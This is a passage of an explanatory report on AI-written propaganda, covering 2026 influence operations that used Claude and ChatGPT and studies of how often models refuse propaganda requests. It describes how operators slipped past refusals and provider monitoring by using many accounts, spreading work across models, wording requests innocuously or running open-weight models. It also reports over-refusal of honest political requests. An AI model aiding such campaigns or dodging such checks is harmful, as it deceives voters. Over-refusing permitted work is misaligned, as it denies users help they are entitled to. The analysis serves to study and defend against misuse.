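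AI has also let one person run something like a newsroom. The operator in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts and a program that requested 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. The operation produced at least 300 stories supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and aimed them at the party's rural supporters with limited literacy. "No one knows the news is fake," the operator wrote. Videos matching the output appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no sign that they spread beyond the channels that posted them.

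Another prediction, that propagandists would use language models to argue with people one at a time, came true on a small scale. The Iranian opposition network used Claude to study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate the activist's style and hold political conversations with their contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, those contacts did not realise an AI was involved. Nobody has measured whether the conversations changed their minds.

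### Getting past an editor

OpenAI compared the campaigns mentioned in the banned accounts and found that those placing false stories in established media reached more people than those relying on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The Iranian operation tried both methods. It invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to improve their articles and pitches, and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. Antoniuk reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that one of these outlets had almost two million Facebook followers. The batches of social media comments the operation generated got few likes, views or replies.

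Not all two million followers would have read the planted articles, which often drew few comments. Some outlets barely checked the articles. One invented author posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can publish without prior review. Other articles had to satisfy an editor, so the quality of the writing mattered. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson and one of Wack's co-authors, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets, and that a similar operation would have found this much harder a few years earlier. This is the clearest 2026 case in which better text seems to have brought a wider audience.

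AI is harder to credit for the reach of the Russian operation, the first that OpenAI has placed in Category 5. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the operators controlled the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America fronted by an invented woman called Mia Clark. Local staff, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, wrote most of its original material. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. AI-generated fakes were a minority of the work, though some spread. A fake recording of a Bolivian water company employee warning of an imminent shutdown in La Paz led the government to issue a denial.

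The high rating came from an old-fashioned hoax. The operators reported that they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news site reported it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. OpenAI found that the same operators had also taken credit for events they had not caused, so their reports are poor evidence of success unless someone else confirms them.

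OpenAI thought both operations closely resembled complex influence operations from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. The Russians also used ChatGPT for reports to their bosses, which gave OpenAI a detailed account of what they were doing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a different network whose operators made the same mistake by asking ChatGPT to write and polish their work reports.

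### Operations the companies cannot see

Most of the 2026 evidence comes from companies that sell language models, and each sees mainly what happens on its own service. Anthropic can watch an operation being planned, but has to rely on public sources once the content is published. It often bans the accounts before a campaign has time to find an audience, so a low Breakout category may partly reflect an early ban. However, Anthropic chose its nine cases because they were notable or new, so they are probably more ambitious than average. These companies also have a commercial interest in showing that they catch people who misuse their products.

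Careful operators are less likely to appear in these reports. The Iranian state propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide, but told Claude where they worked. Outsiders can check some of the companies' conclusions, as All Eyes on Wagner did in the Central African case, but others are disputed. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) announced a ban on Russian accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. According to The Jerusalem Post, the institute rejected a Le Monde report, based on OpenAI's findings, that linked it to foreign information operations. The Post also noted that the institute's social media accounts generally had low engagement.

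Propagandists can also spread their work across several companies' models so that no single company sees all of it. A Chinese influence operator used several models in a case mentioned in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). Propagandists can avoid company monitoring altogether by running an open-weight model on their own machines. Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, concluded that CopyCop did this with versions of Meta's Llama 3.

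*Propaganda Forensics* tested that conclusion by having seven models rewrite both CopyCop's articles and the mainstream French ones. A model tends to change machine-written text less than human-written text. All three Llama models changed CopyCop's articles less than the mainstream ones, as expected if Llama had written them. But so did two models from the Mistral family, so the test supports Insikt Group's conclusion but doesn't prove it. The 84 sites have since shut down, and the study has no data on how many people read them.

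## Do refusals stop models from writing propaganda?

Most of the operations described above got plenty of usable text from models trained to refuse harmful requests. One explanation is that refusal training is still inconsistent and will improve. Another is that most of propagandists' requests give a model no good reason to refuse.

### The 2023 remedy and how it did

Liu and colleagues proposed two kinds of training example. In the simpler kind, the model declines the request. The other kind has it answer with facts, for example by responding to a request for propaganda about a politician with an accurate biography, perhaps with points for and against. They thought the factual answer suited misuse that depends on falsehood. They recommended a polite refusal for terrorist recruitment, since it need not contain any false statement to correct.

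They also measured how often existing models refused. They gave six models 100 prompts for each type of misuse, repeated each prompt five times, and had GPT-4 judge whether each answer was a refusal. The models ranged from GPT-3 davinci, which had no alignment training, to GPT-4, which OpenAI had spent six months aligning.

For smears and terrorist recruitment, models with more alignment training refused more often. For political propaganda, the order was nearly reversed. This was partly because GPT-4, as the judge, counted nonsense as refusal. Unaligned models often answer with nonsense, so davinci's failures to follow the task were scored as refusals. The other reason was that GPT-4, when tested itself, treated requests for political arguments as ordinary writing tasks and complied. A better judge would fix the first problem, but it is much less clear that the second needs fixing, since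 many people have honest reasons to ask for a political argument.

Liu and colleagues stress that alignment depends heavily on its training data. In an alignment dataset that Anthropic published, violence came up very often, while child abuse and self-harm hardly appeared. A model learns to refuse the kinds of request its trainers included. They probably included few requests for propaganda about policy topics such as pensions, so the model may not learn to refuse those.

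### Later tests and what they asked for

Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, avoided the problem of nonsensical answers by putting them in a separate category. They tested 13 models, released between 2019 and April 2024, on 2,200 prompts that followed the stages of a disinformation operation in a British election: news stories, profiles for fake accounts, posts by those accounts, and replies agreeing with the posts. Half the prompts were for a campaign of false voting information, such as a changed election date, and half were for a campaign of invented stories about 50 real members of Parliament. The researchers did not try to get around refusals.

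Only three models (Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro) refused more than 10% of the prompts in either campaign. Across all 13 models, the refusal rate was 12.4% for the campaign about politicians and 6.8% for the one about voting. Another 17.5% and 21.4% of answers, respectively, were "soft" refusals, which missed the point of the request without openly declining it. But the five oldest models produced 83.5% of all the soft refusals and incoherent answers, so many of the soft refusals probably occurred because the models were unable to do the task.

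All three models that refused were more likely to do so when asked to write as a right-wing voter than as a left-wing one. They were also more likely to refuse when the target was a Labour MP rather than a Conservative, or a woman rather than a man, even though the accusations were the same.

When a model complies, readers often can't tell that a machine wrote the text. Williams and colleagues asked 2,340 people in Britain to sort machine-written items from human ones. For nine of the 13 models, participants took the output for human more than half the time on average, and Llama 3 did best at 62%. The participants knew they were looking for machine text and saw 15 items from the same model at each stage, so they had a better chance of noticing repetition than someone scrolling through a social media feed. The models did worst on items falsely claiming that a local election date had changed,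 which people in London took for human 44% of the time on average.

Refusal rates were much lower in an experiment unrelated to elections. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a small social network of AI agents and instructed one agent to promote a false claim. That agent first had to write a persuasive article of 200 to 300 words. Across the 540 claims, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 times (2.4%) and Claude Opus 5 three times (0.6%). The other eight models, including GPT-5.5, never refused.

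The gap between these figures and the British results is weak evidence that models have almost stopped refusing since 2024. The claims concerned things like a non-existent Xiaomi wristband and an extra member of a pop group, which give a model much less reason to refuse than a story about a real politician's arrest. The instructions also told the agent that it believed the claim. Failure to recognise false claims can't explain every article, since a quarter of the claims were impossible, including one about the largest prime number. The models may have complied because the articles seemed harmless.

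In *When Agents Persuade*, researchers at New York University gave models thesis statements drawn from news articles and explicitly asked for a persuasive article in a propaganda style for each. A classifier labelled 99% of GPT-4o's articles as propaganda, 77% of Llama 3.1's and 99% of Mistral Small 3's. A standing instruction not to produce propaganda made no real difference. The classifier did not flag everything. When the researchers asked for ordinary articles, it labelled none of GPT-4o's as propaganda, 14% of Llama's and 25% of Mistral's.

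GPT-4, two other OpenAI models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the same prompt. GPT-4 had readily written political arguments in the 2023 test, so the word "propaganda" may have caused its refusal, though OpenAI had also updated the model between the two tests. If the word did cause it, this kind of refusal mostly stops people who state their purpose.

### Training a model to write plainly

The New York researchers then tried to train Llama 3.1 out of writing propaganda. For each of 1,000 thesis statements they paired a propagandistic article with a plain one, and they used the pairs in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the plain articles. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the plain article more probable relative to the propagandistic one. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) does both at once. If the model gives the plain article probability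 *P*₁ and the propagandistic one *P*₂, ORPO trains it to imitate the plain article and also to increase the ratio of their odds:

[*P*₁ / (1 − *P*₁)] / [*P*₂ / (1 − *P*₂)]

The researchers then asked each version of the model for propaganda on 250 new thesis statements.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Output classed as propaganda | Rhetorical techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 24.1 |
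| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

The last column counts name-calling, loaded language, appeals to fear, flag-waving and exaggeration. The counts are rough because the program that detects these techniques also flags some innocent phrases, such as a prayer for "our state" after an earthquake. Still, two people who read 50 of the ORPO articles without knowing where they came from agreed that at least 49 were not propaganda.

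The training had a large effect on style. Llama learned to write a plainer article about the same thesis, but a plain article can still support a false or misleading claim. *When Agents Persuade* did not test whether readers found the plainer versions less convincing. There is some reason to doubt that they would, so a propagandist might lose little by giving up flag-waving. In the PNAS Nexus experiment, GPT-3's articles failed mainly when they didn't make the intended claim. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, persuasion was closely correlated with the number of factual claims.

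### What the request leaves out

A model usually can't tell from a request, such as one for an argument against Social Security, who is behind the text, whose name will appear on it or where it will be published. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that much of the content they asked for looks harmless on its own. For example, a short profile of a left-wing resident of a British town becomes deceptive only when someone attaches it to a fake account.

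Requests for propaganda are harder to recognise than requests for attack code. Liu and colleagues thought simple filters could catch many requests for attack code, because the user normally has to name or describe the attack. But a propagandist who wants an article translated into French, or rewritten for conservative readers, asks for it in the same words as a newspaper or an advertising agency. For a similar reason, Liu and colleagues were pessimistic about using alignment to prevent social engineering. Much of a model's usefulness depends on its ability to play roles, so they thought conventional defences such as detecting fake accounts might work better. Writing posts in the voice of an invented voter is also role-play, so it raises the same difficulty.

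Refusals hindered some of the 2026 operations. According to Anthropic, Claude refused the Central African operator's most aggressive request, which could have led the security forces to act against real people. In the Malaysian case, Claude refused several times, once after identifying a document as political defamation. Both operators carried on with other requests. The refusals may have protected the people concerned, which matters a good deal, but most of an operation's work consists of smaller jobs such as drafting contracts and rewriting news.

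Refusals also hinder a propagandist very little if they occur at random. If a model refuses a share *r* of requests this way, the propagandist needs an average of 1 / (1 − *r*) requests for every answer. At the 12.4% rate in the British test, that means 14% more requests. Each extra request is cheap, and refusals are quick to spot. A model that always refuses one kind of request is a bigger obstacle, but only if every other model available to the propagandist refuses it too.

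### The cost of refusing more

Developers could train models to refuse far more requests for political writing, but most people who make these requests are not running covert campaigns. Suppose one request in a thousand comes from a propagandist, and a model refuses 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. It would refuse about 55 honest requests for every one from a propagandist. The real proportions are unknown, but propagandists would have to make a sizeable share of the requests before the ratio became favorable.

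Williams and colleagues found that Llama 2 and Gemma refused some of 50 ordinary questions about elections as well as many of the malicious prompts. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused malicious prompts but answered the ordinary questions, which suggests that careful training can reduce over-refusal. But those questions only asked for information, and it would be harder to tell a campaign volunteer's request for a persuasive leaflet from a propagandist's.

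Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to distinguish refusals that prevent harm from political censorship. They gave seven models 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, based on censored tweets and on subjects that are sensitive in China. Outright refusals ranged from about 20% for Mixtral, a French model, to 63% for a small version of Llama 3.1. The researchers then stripped each prompt down to its topics and asked only whether the model could answer questions about them. If a model still refused, they called it censorship, since a topic alone harms nobody. They measured the change as

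*S* = 1 − *R*c / *R*r

where *R*r is the refusal rate for the full prompts and *R*c the rate for the topics alone. GPT-4o's rate fell from 37.4% to 7%, so *S* was 81%. For a version of DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the rate fell from 25.8% to 11.8%, and *S* was only 54%. The small Llama model also scored low, at 58%, but 87% of its answers to the topic questions were unusable, so that figure rests on the few that remained.

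The results show that some models refuse because of the subject, whatever the user wants to do with it, so they would refuse a historian as readily as a troll farm. Calling all of these refusals "censorship" is too strong, though, since a model may decline a vague question for other reasons.

Governments can also use refusals for their own propaganda. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment methods work equally well no matter who chooses the values. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. This is technically the same remedy that Liu and colleagues proposed, applied to a different list of requests. Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, but they also want competing models for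 users to choose from and better ways to check what developers have trained a model to do.

### Open-weight models

Even a perfect refusal policy would not constrain people who run open-weight models. Ball and Hackemann note that further training can undo alignment training. The plain-writing version of Llama 3.1 is even easier to get around, because people can still download the original.

A propagandist often wouldn't need to change anything to avoid refusals. In the British election test, Mistral refused none of the 2,200 malicious prompts. Llama 3, whose output passed for human most often, refused fewer than one in ten in either campaign. Williams and colleagues ran compressed versions of both models, which are easier to run on one's own computer. Propaganda also doesn't require the newest model. GPT-3 davinci came close to matching human propagandists in the 2021 survey, and much better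 models are now free to download.

Refusals by the big companies' models may still put off casual users, or people who lack the skill to run a model themselves. Nobody has measured how many would-be propagandists give up after a refusal. A government agency or a commercial influence firm is unlikely to give up.

### Watching the account

A company that runs its own model can look at many requests from the same account, which gives it some of the context that is missing when the model decides whether to refuse a single request. One article about Rwanda is weak evidence of a propaganda campaign, but articles from one account for dozens of supposedly independent newspapers are hard to explain innocently. Anthropic trains its detection systems on signs that someone is planning a campaign, choosing targets and writing the material.

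Companies also learn about operations from outside tips. The project All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to the Central African operation, and a tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its service led Anthropic to the Kenyan marketer. Once Anthropic has identified an operation, it builds automatic detection for that operator's habits and shares web addresses and account names with other companies.

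A refusal blocks only one request, while a ban blocks all of an operator's requests, including those that look innocent. But a ban may come only after the operator has published thousands of articles, as the French agency LKM had. Banned operators can also sign up again, and Anthropic expects the operator in Bangladesh, who had already used 29 accounts, to try.

Account monitoring has its own drawbacks. It requires a company to examine what its customers write about politics, and the evidence can be ambiguous even when the company reviews a whole account. LKM and the Kenyan marketer, for example, also did ordinary commercial work. A company that acted on weaker evidence would catch more operations but also ban more legitimate campaigners.

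When someone runs an open-weight model privately, the first outsiders who can intervene are the social media platforms and editors who receive the finished text.
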